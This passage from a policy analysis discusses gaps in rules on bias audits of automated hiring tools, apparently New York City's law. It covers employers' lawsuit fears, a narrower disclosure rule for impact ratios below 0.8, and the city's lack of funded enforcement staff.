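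Reporting rules do less to reduce employers' fear of lawsuits. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers that publish an audit required by local law. Such protection would encourage honest reporting, but broad protection would take away applicants' means of redress. The early version of SB 813 faced the same objection. A narrower rule could require an employer with a ratio below 0.8 to publish an explanation and a date for retesting, without limiting anyone's right to sue.

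Better rules also require people to apply them. The 17 potential violations in New York involved existing rules and were in audits the department had already reviewed. The city had passed the law without funding anyone with the expertise to spot such violations.
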